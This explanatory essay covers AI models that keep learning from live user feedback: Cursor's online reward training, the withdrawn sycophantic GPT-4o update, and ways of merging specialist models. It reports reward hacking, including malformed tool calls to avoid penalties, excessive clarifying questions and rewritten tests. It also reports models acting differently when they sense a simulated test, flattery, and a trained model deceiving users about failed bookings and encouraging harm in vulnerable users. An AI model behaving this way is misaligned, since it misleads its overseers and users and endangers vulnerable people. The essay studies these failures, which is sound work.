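Cursor first used the method on Tab, a smaller model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of

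0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training teaches the model to show nothing when p is lower. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and any further suggestions it leads to.

Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next training step. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit came from showing people fewer suggestions they didn't want.

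Composer's sessions are longer, and its reward is more complicated. Software in the editor records how users respond, usually within an hour of an edit, and Cursor turns these records into reward signals for its five-hour update cycle. Cursor keeps the exact reward secret. In *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a Sequoia Capital podcast from May 2026, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, said only that the company looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" with the output.

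### Why the data has to be fresh

Cursor works fast because its training method needs data from the current model. For Tab, the method estimates the direction in which to change the weights θ as

∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) · ∇ log π_θ(a | s) ].

J is the average reward, s is the state of the programmer's code, a is the model's action, and R is the reward for that action. The last term is the change in weights that would make that action more likely, so each action pushes the weights towards or away from repeating it, in proportion to its reward. E is the average over actions that the current model takes. Records from before an update describe the actions of a different model.

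Suppose a checkpoint suggests a comment above every function, and programmers reject most of these suggestions. One update might be enough to limit the comments to places where people want them. A second update on the same records would suppress the comments again, because the records still contain thousands of rejections, and the model might stop offering them even where they are welcome. Jackson and colleagues give this kind of overshoot as one reason to avoid old data. Developers can correct for old data by reweighting the records, but the correction becomes unreliable as the model being trained diverges from the one that produced them.

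Cassano said that training on fresh data leaves the computers idle for long periods while Cursor waits for new sessions. Each user request also produces only one outcome. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for Composer, pointed out in the same podcast that in a simulation the model can try the same task 16 or 128 times. Comparing those attempts helps to show whether a failure came from a hard task or a poor choice. With one attempt per request, the signal is noisy, so Cursor needs very large batches to make progress.

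### The results and the later versions

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a model. Edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%.

These gains are modest, and Cursor published no error margins or starting levels for them. The measures also closely resemble the reactions that the training rewards. An edit may persist because it is correct or because nobody has reread it. By comparison, Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, the company's own set of coding tasks, up from 44.2% for Composer 1.5. That improvement came mainly from other kinds of training.

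The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion weights, further on code and then with reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions. According to Cassano, Cursor was also updating the live model every few hours based on users' reactions. It couldn't build a model from scratch that way, because people won't use a bad model long enough for it to learn from them.

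Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the next version's progress to other changes, including 25 times as many synthetic tasks, and does not mention retraining on live users. Another change is for sessions so long that a single reward at the end hardly shows which step went wrong. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and sees how the hint changes the model's choices. It then trains the model to make those choices without the hint.

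Data from Cursor's users has since helped train a more general model, Grok 4.5. Cursor trained it jointly with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported its release in July. Cursor reports that the training data included trillions of tokens from its product, including exchanges between programmers and coding agents. For Grok 4.7, Cursor and SpaceXAI weighted reinforcement learning towards problems that take many hours. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed its coding app Grok Build in November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Cassano's remarks predate the Grok models, so they don't show whether those models also get new weights every few hours.

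Lessons stored in a model's weights don't carry over when the developer switches to a different base model. Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, so it did not inherit whatever Composer 1.5's weights had learned from users. The developer can carry some of those lessons forward by keeping the logs and training the next model on them.

### Two habits nobody chose

A reward hack is behaviour that earns a good score, or avoids a bad one, without doing what the developer wanted the score to measure. Jackson and colleagues report two hacks that live training produced in Composer.

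Composer acts through tool calls, which are commands for the editor to do things such as read a file or run a test. The editor can't carry out a malformed call, and Cursor originally discarded examples containing one. Composer then began sending malformed calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward.

Ordinary training can produce this trick in small steps, although Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" the trick. Suppose success earns +1 and failure −1, and the model solves a kind of hard task 10% of the time. Its genuine attempts average −0.8. A broken call has no direct effect on the weights, because Cursor drops it from the data. Each update makes genuine attempts at such tasks less likely. Because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, other actions become more likely, including the broken call.

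On easy tasks, where 90% of attempts succeed, genuine attempts average +0.8, so the same process makes broken calls rarer. After many updates, broken calls occur mostly on hard tasks, which looks deliberate but requires only that the network has some internal estimate of its chance of success. Jackson and colleagues presume that Tab forms a similar estimate of whether a programmer will accept a suggestion. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

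In the other hack, Composer increasingly asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from its edits, so a risky edit could lose points, while a question avoided this penalty because it contained no code. Asking is useful when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that asking never became the worse choice, however often the model did it. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not found the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

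Both hacks resemble something Tab was meant to learn, which is when to show nothing. Tab gets a reward of zero for showing nothing, which is reasonable because the programmer hadn't asked for a suggestion. But someone who asks Composer to fix a bug loses something when it sends a broken command or yet another question, and the reward didn't include that loss.

Every copy of the model shared these habits, because Cursor calculates rewards after a session and applies them to the shared weights. The failures that encouraged broken calls came from many people's hard tasks, so the habit could appear for a programmer whose own sessions had contributed nothing to it. Pooled reward produced these habits without any copy choosing them. No copy needed to know how Cursor processed its records or to try to influence a later checkpoint.

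Each gap in the reward pushes the weights in its own direction, so several hacks can appear, together or in turn, without any common aim. A system that finds a new trick after its developer blocks an old one therefore need not be pursuing a goal by changing its means. Jackson and colleagues report no copies acting to preserve a habit through training.

### Which hacks users would notice

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training creates more opportunities for hacking, because the model can exploit any flaw in how Cursor collects and scores data. They argue that it also makes hacks harder to get away with, because real users want their work done and will object, whereas a simulation just gives a cheating model a higher score. Each attempted hack therefore helps Cursor find a flaw to fix.

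This is plausible for the two hacks Cursor describes. A programmer who asks for a fix and gets a third question will be annoyed. But Cursor credits its monitoring with catching the drop in edits, and one user's complaint would not have revealed a trend across all users.

The argument is weaker for shortcuts that users often miss. Suppose a user rewards work that appears correct with +1 and work that appears wrong with −1. An honest attempt succeeds with probability p, and the user notices a shortcut with probability q. Honest work then averages 2p − 1 and the shortcut averages 1 − 2q, so the shortcut earns more whenever

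q < 1 − p.

For example, the model might rewrite a test so that faulty code passes it. If honest work succeeds 70% of the time, its average reward is 0.4. If users catch one rewritten test in ten, the average reward for rewriting tests is 0.8. Honest work has the higher average only if users catch more than 30% of the rewritten tests, or more than 80% on tasks where honest work succeeds only 20% of the time. User feedback therefore does least to discourage the shortcut on the hardest tasks, where users may also be least able to judge the result.

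Some faults show up only long after Cursor has trained on the session. A login page can work in a demonstration and still let an attacker in six months later. Other faults affect people who never took part in the session, such as a colleague who has to maintain needlessly tangled code. Users can also reward behavior they shouldn't, as they did with the flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Composer 2.5 produced subtler workarounds during simulated training. In one kind of task, Cursor has an agent delete a feature from a project, asks the model to rebuild it, and checks the result with the project's tests. In one case the model decoded a leftover cache file to recover the deleted function's signature, which specifies its inputs and outputs. In another, it reconstructed a third-party interface by decompiling Java bytecode, the machine-readable form of a program. Cursor found these cases with AI monitoring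 tools. No real users were involved, and a customer who received a working feature might not have objected to the workaround.

### Testing a model that keeps changing

Monitoring a few known habits is easier than checking that a model is still safe in general after hundreds of updates. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, that learns continuously from its users. In tests before release, it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security holes, and writes secure code by default.

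Over the next six months, CodeBot learns more about attacks from security researchers who have good reasons to discuss them. It also starts giving in sooner when users push back after a refusal, because it is trained on user satisfaction and users are more satisfied when it gives in. Many of these users are honest, such as professionals testing their own company's defences. But criminals who receive working malware are satisfied too, and their victims don't rate the sessions.

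*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes the underlying problem as developers losing their last-mover advantage. Developers can now finish safety training, audit the model, and release it with its weights frozen. If the model keeps learning after release, its most recent training comes from data that nobody selected for safety. Some jobs may teach it bad habits, just as people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data also helps less, because an attacker could supply it later in pieces too small to raise suspicion.

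Cursor's users, unlike CodeBot's, only get checkpoints that have passed a test, but the published tests mostly measure coding quality. CursorBench uses tasks from the company's own engineers, with a median description of 390 characters and a median solution that changes 181 lines. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* also lists tests of ambiguous requests, instruction-following, code quality, reactions to interruption, and whether the model refrains from editing when a user only asks a question. CursorBench would probably expose a model that had almost stopped editing. But none of the tests on that list includes requests for malware, so a model could pass them all even if its refusals had declined as CodeBot's did.

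Adding a refusal test would help if Cursor compared each new checkpoint with the original one. Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests, and each update lowers this by 0.1 percentage points. With 1,000 test requests, the measured difference between successive checkpoints would typically vary by about 0.6 points by chance, which would hide the decline. After 50 updates, or a little over ten days at Cursor's fastest pace, the model would refuse only 93%, and a comparison with the original checkpoint would easily show the drop.

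The test must also resemble real use. Cassano said that Composer can sometimes distinguish a simulated environment from a real one, and that it tries tricks in the simulated one to earn more reward. Cursor runs CursorBench on the same infrastructure as its simulated training, so a model that can detect simulation might behave better in the test than with customers. In the Oxford example, CodeBot becomes more cautious whenever a request looks like an evaluation.

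A developer could also repeat the safety training. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests a small amount of character training, which reinforces the values and manner the developer wants, before each day's release. Safety training would then come last again in every cycle. It could keep the damage within limits without undoing all of it each time. If each update lowers refusals by 0.1 points, and the safety training then recovers a fifth of the total loss so far, the loss levels off at 0.4 points, because (0.4 + 0.1) × 0.8 = 0.4.

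That calculation assumes the training recovers a steady share of the loss and the harm from each update stays the same size. If the safety training doesn't affect a behaviour, nothing would stop the loss in that behaviour from growing. If the developer trains on the same requests it uses for testing, the model may learn to pass the test without becoming safer on other requests.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative would therefore also like to check the model's internals. If researchers could identify the parts of the network that produce refusals, they could check after each update whether those parts were intact, and perhaps notice damage before the model's behaviour changed. Current methods for examining networks mostly assume a model that stays the same, and researchers don't yet have mature ways to track these parts through repeated training.

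## GPT-4o and the pooled approval of its users

Programmers can run Composer's code to see whether it works, but someone who asks a chatbot about a marriage or a business plan may have to judge the answer on first impression alone. In April 2025, OpenAI used people's ratings of such answers in an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran its chatbot, ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a behaviour known as sycophancy. Every copy of the new version behaved this way, including those serving people who had never rated an answer.

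### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2 May 2025) explains that the April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT keeps about a user from earlier chats) and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

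OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, suppose a frank answer scores 0.2 higher than a flattering one on the primary signal but 0.3 lower on user ratings. If ratings make up 30% of the total reward, the frank answer scores higher overall by 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.05. If they make up 50%, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.05, and training pushes the model toward flattery.

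The company called this an early assessment and said each change "may have played a part". It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. Its two posts don't give the weight of the new signal, the number of ratings behind it, or the result of repeating the training without it.

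The posts also differ on how new the use of ratings was. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from 29 April, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and said it already used thumbs ratings to shape its models. Three days later, it called the reward based on these ratings "additional". Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, took this to mean that OpenAI had never built such a reward before. He also considered any use of thumbs-up data risky. Both of OpenAI's descriptions could be accurate if it had previously used the ratings in another way.

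Before release, the new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of the release tests measured. OpenAI released it because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI's A/B tests, like Cursor's, partly measured what training had rewarded, because their results include thumbs ratings.

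According to OpenAI, the released model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT wrote.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see a problem with the model's behaviour, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation, to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It has since committed to testing for sycophancy and to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good.

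### How separate ratings add up

Pooled ratings can train a model to flatter everyone even if nobody asks for that. Suppose one person believes that a vegan diet is healthy and gives a thumbs-up when ChatGPT agrees, while another believes the opposite and does the same. Their ratings roughly cancel on the question of diet, but both reward agreeing with the user. That shared effect adds up, much as a small change common to thousands of phones remains after Gboard averages their updates. Because training changes the shared weights, a third person who asks about diet also gets a more agreeable answer.

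Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on such preferences makes a model more sycophantic. In the idealised form of reinforcement learning they study, an answer y to a prompt x ends up with probability

π_after(y | x) ∝ π_before(y | x) · e^{β·r(x, y)},

where r is the reward and β sets how strongly training favours high rewards over staying close to the original model. Consider prompts in which the user has made a mistake. If all agreeing answers earn the same reward, and all correcting answers earn another, the odds of agreeing are multiplied by e^{β·gap}, where the gap is the difference between the two rewards.

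Suppose the model used to agree with such mistakes 20% of the time, so the odds were 0.25. With a gap of 0.1 and β = 10, the odds rise to 0.25 × 2.72 = 0.68, and the model agrees about 40% of the time. If it had agreed only 0.1% of the time, the same gap would have raised that to about 0.3%. So a slight preference among raters can change behaviour a lot, but mostly where the model already gave both responses fairly often.

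Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward signals have such a gap, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When they drew several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

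Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own prompts, as ChatGPT users normally do with the thumbs buttons. They reason that a person who holds a mistaken belief is likely to prefer an answer that agrees with it.

The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.1 would be just enough to stop agreement from rising. The penalty requires software that reliably recognises such agreement, and a model could learn to agree in ways the software misses.

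### Finding the users on whom manipulation works

About five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on ratings could produce behavior well beyond flattery. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open chat model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. In each round, the researchers trained the model on its highest- and lowest-rated conversations, then collected new conversations with the updated version.

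The experiments used four kinds of conversation: therapy-like talks, travel and ticket bookings, advice about risky actions, and political questions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy talks, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user wanted encouragement. In the booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, and the model learned to claim that it had made the booking, because the simulated users could not see the error and disliked hearing about it.

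At first every simulated user rewarded such answers, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore reduced the share of vulnerable users, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It also did this when the descriptions did not directly call the vulnerable users gullible.

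The other users' ratings did not cancel out this behaviour because the network could distinguish the two groups from its input text and learn a separate response for each, just as a keyboard model can learn two uses of the same phrase. This also makes the problem hard to find. If the model misbehaves with only 2% of users, a test that averages over all users can change by at most two percentage points. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

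Williams and colleagues tried two main countermeasures:

- They mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy talks, but it improved the model's benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was.
- They had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter was clearly best. In some settings the model still became consistently harmful by learning from borderline conversations that had passed the filter. In the booking task it stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of making them, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

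The experiment used only simulated users, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the setup were unrealistic. Their argument depends on only a small minority of real people rewarding harmful answers in this way. The experiment does not show how large that minority is, or whether GPT-4o ever targeted particular users.

### What later studies have added

Some of the missing evidence from real users comes from Meta. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained a reward model to predict which of its chatbot's answers would receive a heart reaction from users. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. Meta then used this reward model, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train a model with 70 billion parameters. In this way, the approval of a few people can affect everybody, because the reward model can score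 any answer, whether or not its reader would have reacted.

In live tests with at least a million prompts per version, the most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts than the baseline. Its tone became more cheerful, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. A less strongly trained version received 9.7% more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%. Because people rarely give hearts to refusals, the reward model tended to score even justified refusals low. Meta relied on the safety reward to counteract this.

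*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that one determined user's ratings could be enough to change what a shared model tells everyone.

Two studies from late 2026 challenge the idea that people's preferences are the main source of sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets in which people chose between pairs of chatbot answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The margin was often largest where the user was right and agreeing was appropriate.

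The exceptions matter for ChatGPT, however. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer won by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts, but lost by 2.3 points in a dataset with paid annotators from five countries. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings probably resemble the Chatbot Arena votes more closely, which fits the conjecture about people judging answers to their own prompts.

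In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three benchmarks to track sycophancy through the training of three open models. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had afterward. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. On this evidence, much of the sycophancy comes from the text and example answers that developers choose for earlier training.

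That need not contradict OpenAI's account. A signal can restrain sycophancy only if it already exists, and amplification in Shapira and colleagues' formula also requires some existing agreement. None of the three open models learned from the live ratings of a mass-market chatbot, so the results may not apply to GPT-4o. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) also notes that early evidence of sycophancy before chat training did not replicate on OpenAI's models.

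Replacing users with AI judges does not necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on an AI judge's scores, using values such as empathy and social harmony that they chose as likely to favour agreement. The model agreed inappropriately about three points more often when the judge's instructions emphasised these values than when they played them down. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points, without any training. This supports OpenAI's suspicion that memory can contribute, although it doesn't show how much it did in April 2025.

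### Is approval a goal of the model?

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines a sycophantic model as one that single-mindedly pursues human approval. But training on ratings can produce flattery even in a model that doesn't have approval as a goal. The training makes agreeable answers more likely, and a copy can then give them without predicting whether anyone will approve.

One of Meta's results looks very much like a habit. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. After training, the model said "bye" more often, and in one conversation it kept saying goodbye while the user typed gibberish. A copy trying to get hearts would probably have tried something else after the second or third goodbye.

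The experiments by Williams and colleagues are harder to interpret, because their model treated people differently according to what they would reward, although two habits, each triggered by a different kind of user, would produce the same behaviour. The change from lying about bookings to talking people out of them happened between separate training runs, one with the filter and one without. So although it looks like a new way to pursue the same goal, no single model changed its approach when lying stopped working.

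When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning often included plans to manipulate users, usually justified as being for the users' own good. Williams and colleagues left open whether this showed intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at an answer.

A better test would keep the weights fixed and change what earns approval. Suppose a copy can see that a user gives a thumbs-down to praise and a thumbs-up whenever it finds a mistake. If it keeps praising her, its flattery is a habit. If it starts looking for mistakes, approval may be its goal, but it may also just be doing what she seems to want.

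To separate those explanations, the tester needs a user whose requests and ratings conflict. He asks for blunt criticism, but in the past he has rated it low and rated praise highly. A copy that follows instructions would criticise his work, while a copy that seeks approval would praise it. If the same copy criticised her work and praised his, the case for a goal would be much stronger, especially if it also found ways to win approval that its training had never rewarded. OpenAI's posts report no test like this, so the evidence on GPT-4o supports a disposition but doesn't establish a goal.

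A copy that sought approval might do so only within its own conversation, without any goal that spans updates. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that copies tried to keep the thumbs signal in the next round of training or to stop OpenAI from restoring the old version. Yang and colleagues mention a backlash from users who had come to depend on GPT-4o, but people may defend a model they like without any prompting from it.

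### One update, reversed by people

The April update pooled the approval of many users, but it was a single release. OpenAI's staff chose to train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, launched the model despite testers' doubts, and withdrew it when they saw the result. They could do so fairly easily because the previous version was only days out of date.

Continuous pooling would make each of these steps harder. OpenAI took about three days from the start of the release to recognise the problem. At Cursor's fastest pace, a developer could release 14 more updates in that time, and might train them partly on the reactions of people the model had already flattered. The developer would then have to work out which checkpoint was the last good one, and restoring it would discard everything useful that the copies had learned since.

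Frequent updates could produce the same flattery even if each one is much weaker. In the earlier example, one update with β = 10 raised agreement with users' mistakes from 20% to 40%. With β = 1, one update raises it only to about 22%. But if each update starts from the previous checkpoint and the reward gap stays the same, ten such updates raise agreement to 40%, and fifty raise it to 97%.

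## Merging copies that have specialised

A developer can let groups of copies specialise, for example in contracts and accounts, and then combine them, leaving out any specialist that has learned to flatter its users. The method of combining the others determines what the combined model keeps from them.

### Forgetting and interference

Training specialists separately avoids teaching one network several jobs in turn, which often causes catastrophic forgetting. Many skills depend on the same weights, and training changes those weights only to reduce the error on the current data. Suppose one weight works best at 1 for contracts and at 3 for accounts, and the error on each job is the squared distance from its best value. A network that learns contracts and then accounts ends with the weight at 3, so its error on contracts rises from 0 to 4. Training on both jobs together would settle at 2,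 with an error of 1 on each. A real network has billions of weights, and some settings may suit both jobs well, but training on accounts alone doesn't favour them over settings that suit only accounts.

New training can also break the connection between two parts of a network. In *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era*, O'Neill and Partridge (2026) give the example of one part that learns to signal danger and another that learns to respond to that signal. If later training changes the signal, the second part stops responding, even though its own weights haven't changed. O'Neill and Partridge argue that new learning therefore does more damage the more a model already knows. They expect thousands of narrow specialists that share no weights, with a router choosing one for each request. A lesson about invoices would then stay in the accounts model, and the system would contain many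 persistent learners instead of one. Their employer, Baseten, sells hosting for such systems, so it has a commercial interest in this forecast.

Combining the specialists' weights pools what they learned, but their changes can interfere with each other. Two specialists may have changed the same weight in opposite directions, or one may have made an important change where the others made only small, unimportant ones. Combining the weights can then weaken or cancel changes that a specialist needed.

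### Adapters

An adapter is a small, removable set of weights that a developer trains on top of a frozen model, such as a low-rank correction in federated learning. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has about 16.8 million entries. With an adapter of rank 8, the developer instead trains two thin tables with a total of 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 entries, or 0.4% as many.

The developer can keep one adapter for contracts and another for accounts, and load whichever a job needs. Removing an adapter restores the original model exactly, so a bad adapter does no lasting damage to the original's skills or refusals. But a copy running only the accounts adapter lacks the lessons in the contracts adapter. To give every copy both, the developer can merge the adapters with the same methods that work for fully retrained models, as long as it first multiplies each adapter's two thin tables together to get the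 whole correction.

### Adding the differences

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, proposed a simple way to merge. They subtract the original weights from each specialist's weights, which leaves the difference that training made, τ_i = θ_i − θ_base. The merged weights are then

θ_merged = θ_base + λ · Σ_i τ_i,

where λ is a scale factor that they choose by testing on examples held back from training. With n specialists, λ = 1/n gives the plain average of their weights. As in federated averaging, the specialists should all start from the same weights.

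Suppose specialist A changed two weights by (0.8, 0.1) and specialist B changed the same weights by (−0.6, 0.5). Plain averaging gives (0.1, 0.3), which nearly erases A's largest change, the +0.8, because B moved that weight the other way. Adding the changes in full (λ = 1) gives (0.2, 0.6), which keeps only a quarter of the +0.8.

Such direct conflict seems to be the exception. In image-recognition models, Ilharco and colleagues found that the differences for separate tasks were usually close to perpendicular, meaning their overall directions had little in common. Merges of two specialists kept 98.9% of their accuracy on average, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%.

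The same arithmetic can remove a behaviour. Ilharco and colleagues trained GPT-2 on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting weight changes from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before.

### Resolving conflicts with TIES

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, designed a method to reduce interference. It has three steps, shown here with the same two specialists:

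1. Trim the small changes. TIES normally keeps the largest 20% of each specialist's changes and sets the rest to zero, which hardly affected the specialists' own performance in tests. In this example, trimming every change smaller than 0.2 turns A into (0.8, 0) and leaves B at (−0.6, 0.5).
2. Choose a direction for each weight. TIES adds up the positive and negative changes separately and picks the direction with the larger total. For the first weight, +0.8 outweighs −0.6. For the second, only +0.5 remains.
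3. Average the changes that go in the chosen direction, ignoring zeros and opposing changes. The result is (0.8, 0.5).

The developer multiplies this result by a scale factor and adds it to the original weights. A now keeps its main lesson at full strength, and B keeps its lesson in the second weight. But B's −0.6 has no effect on the merged model.

Yadav, Tam and colleagues tested TIES with adapters for eleven language tasks on a model with three billion weights. The separate specialists scored 71.4% on average, the TIES merge 66.4% and task arithmetic 63.9%. The TIES merge scored 72.0% when its directions came from a model trained on all eleven tasks together, so most of the loss came from choosing wrong directions. Taking directions from the jointly trained model isn't a practical fix, because that model scored 73.1% and a developer who already had it would have little use for the merge.

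### Distilling several specialists into one model

Distillation combines what the specialists do instead of combining their weights. The AI researcher Beren Millidge has proposed doing this in batches for deployed copies. The developer collects prompts from each job, has the specialist for that job answer them, and trains one student model to give similar answers. The student can learn from the text alone, or from the probabilities the specialist gave to each possible next word. In the second version, training adjusts the student's weights θ to minimise

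Σ_i w_i · E_{x from job i} [ KL( p_i(· | x) ‖ p_θ(· | x) ) ].

Here p_i and p_θ are the probabilities that specialist i and the student assign to the next word after text x, and w_i is the importance the developer assigns to job i. KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the specialist's, and is zero when they match.

If two specialists answer the same prompt differently, the student learns a compromise. Suppose the contracts specialist gives "shall" a 90% probability and the accounts specialist gives it 30%. If training weights the two specialists equally, the student's best match is 60%. The developer can often avoid this by sending each prompt only to the specialist for that job. The student can then learn to write "shall" in contracts and something else in accounts.

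In distillation, the student doesn't need the same starting weights as its teachers, or even the same architecture, so distillation could carry lessons over to a new base model. Cursor would have needed this when it moved Composer to Kimi K2.5. Task arithmetic and TIES cannot do this, because they need weights that correspond one to one.

However, distillation requires far more computation than adding weights, and the student may forget old skills while it learns new ones. It can also miss a rare lesson if no prompt calls for it. For example, an accounts specialist may know how to handle a bankrupt supplier, but if no prompt mentions one, the student gets no example to copy. Leaving out prompts that elicit an unwanted trait may not block it, because a student can sometimes pick up a teacher's traits from seemingly unrelated outputs.

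### How many specialists fit into one model

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, built 10,866 merged models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. They combined up to nine specialists, covering five branches of mathematics, three sciences and computer code. Their measure was loss, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. On average, the loss followed

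L(k) = L_∞ + A / (k + b),

where k is the number of specialists, L_∞ is the level that the loss approaches as k grows, and A and b are constants fitted to the data. If b is close to zero, the formula implies that the first six specialists bring about 94% of the improvement between one and nine. The measured share was just over 90%. With eight specialists and 32 billion weights, the four merging methods they compared, including plain averaging and TIES, differed by only about 2%.

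These results are averages over many merges, so they don't show that each specialist kept its own skill. Test scores also levelled off sooner than the loss did. On two models, one with about three billion weights and the other with about eight billion, most of the gain came from the first three specialists.

In *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) merged two to ten adapters, using two methods that search for good combinations. Scores on most of their tests stopped improving at about four to six adapters. For example, one method scored 10.1% on a mathematics test with two adapters, 16.2% with four and 15.0% with ten. The limit may depend on model size. In a second experiment, moving from three adapters to five lowered a physics score from 56.7 to 55.2 on a model with two billion weights, but raised it from 56.3 to 57.1 on one with eight billion.

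Merging can work well in a large commercial model. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on a model with 111 billion weights, found that linear merging lowered scores by an average of only 1.8% compared with the specialists, with the largest drop in coding.

How well specialists merge also depends on the model they started from. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (Yadav, Vu and colleagues, 2024) scored merged models relative to their specialists, with 1 meaning no loss. In models with eight billion weights, going from two specialists to eight lowered the score from 0.66 to 0.39. When the specialists started from a version already trained to follow instructions, the score fell only from 0.91 to 0.86. A chat assistant has already had such training, so the second result is probably the better guide for deployed copies.

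Specialists that train for longer can become harder to merge. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) trained language specialists for either 256 or 2,048 steps. The longer training raised the specialists' own accuracy from 78.2% to 81.9%, but made the merged model at least 2.4% less accurate with every merging method. The largest model tested had three billion weights. If the effect holds for larger models, a developer would have to weigh better specialists against a worse merged model, and might do better to merge more often.

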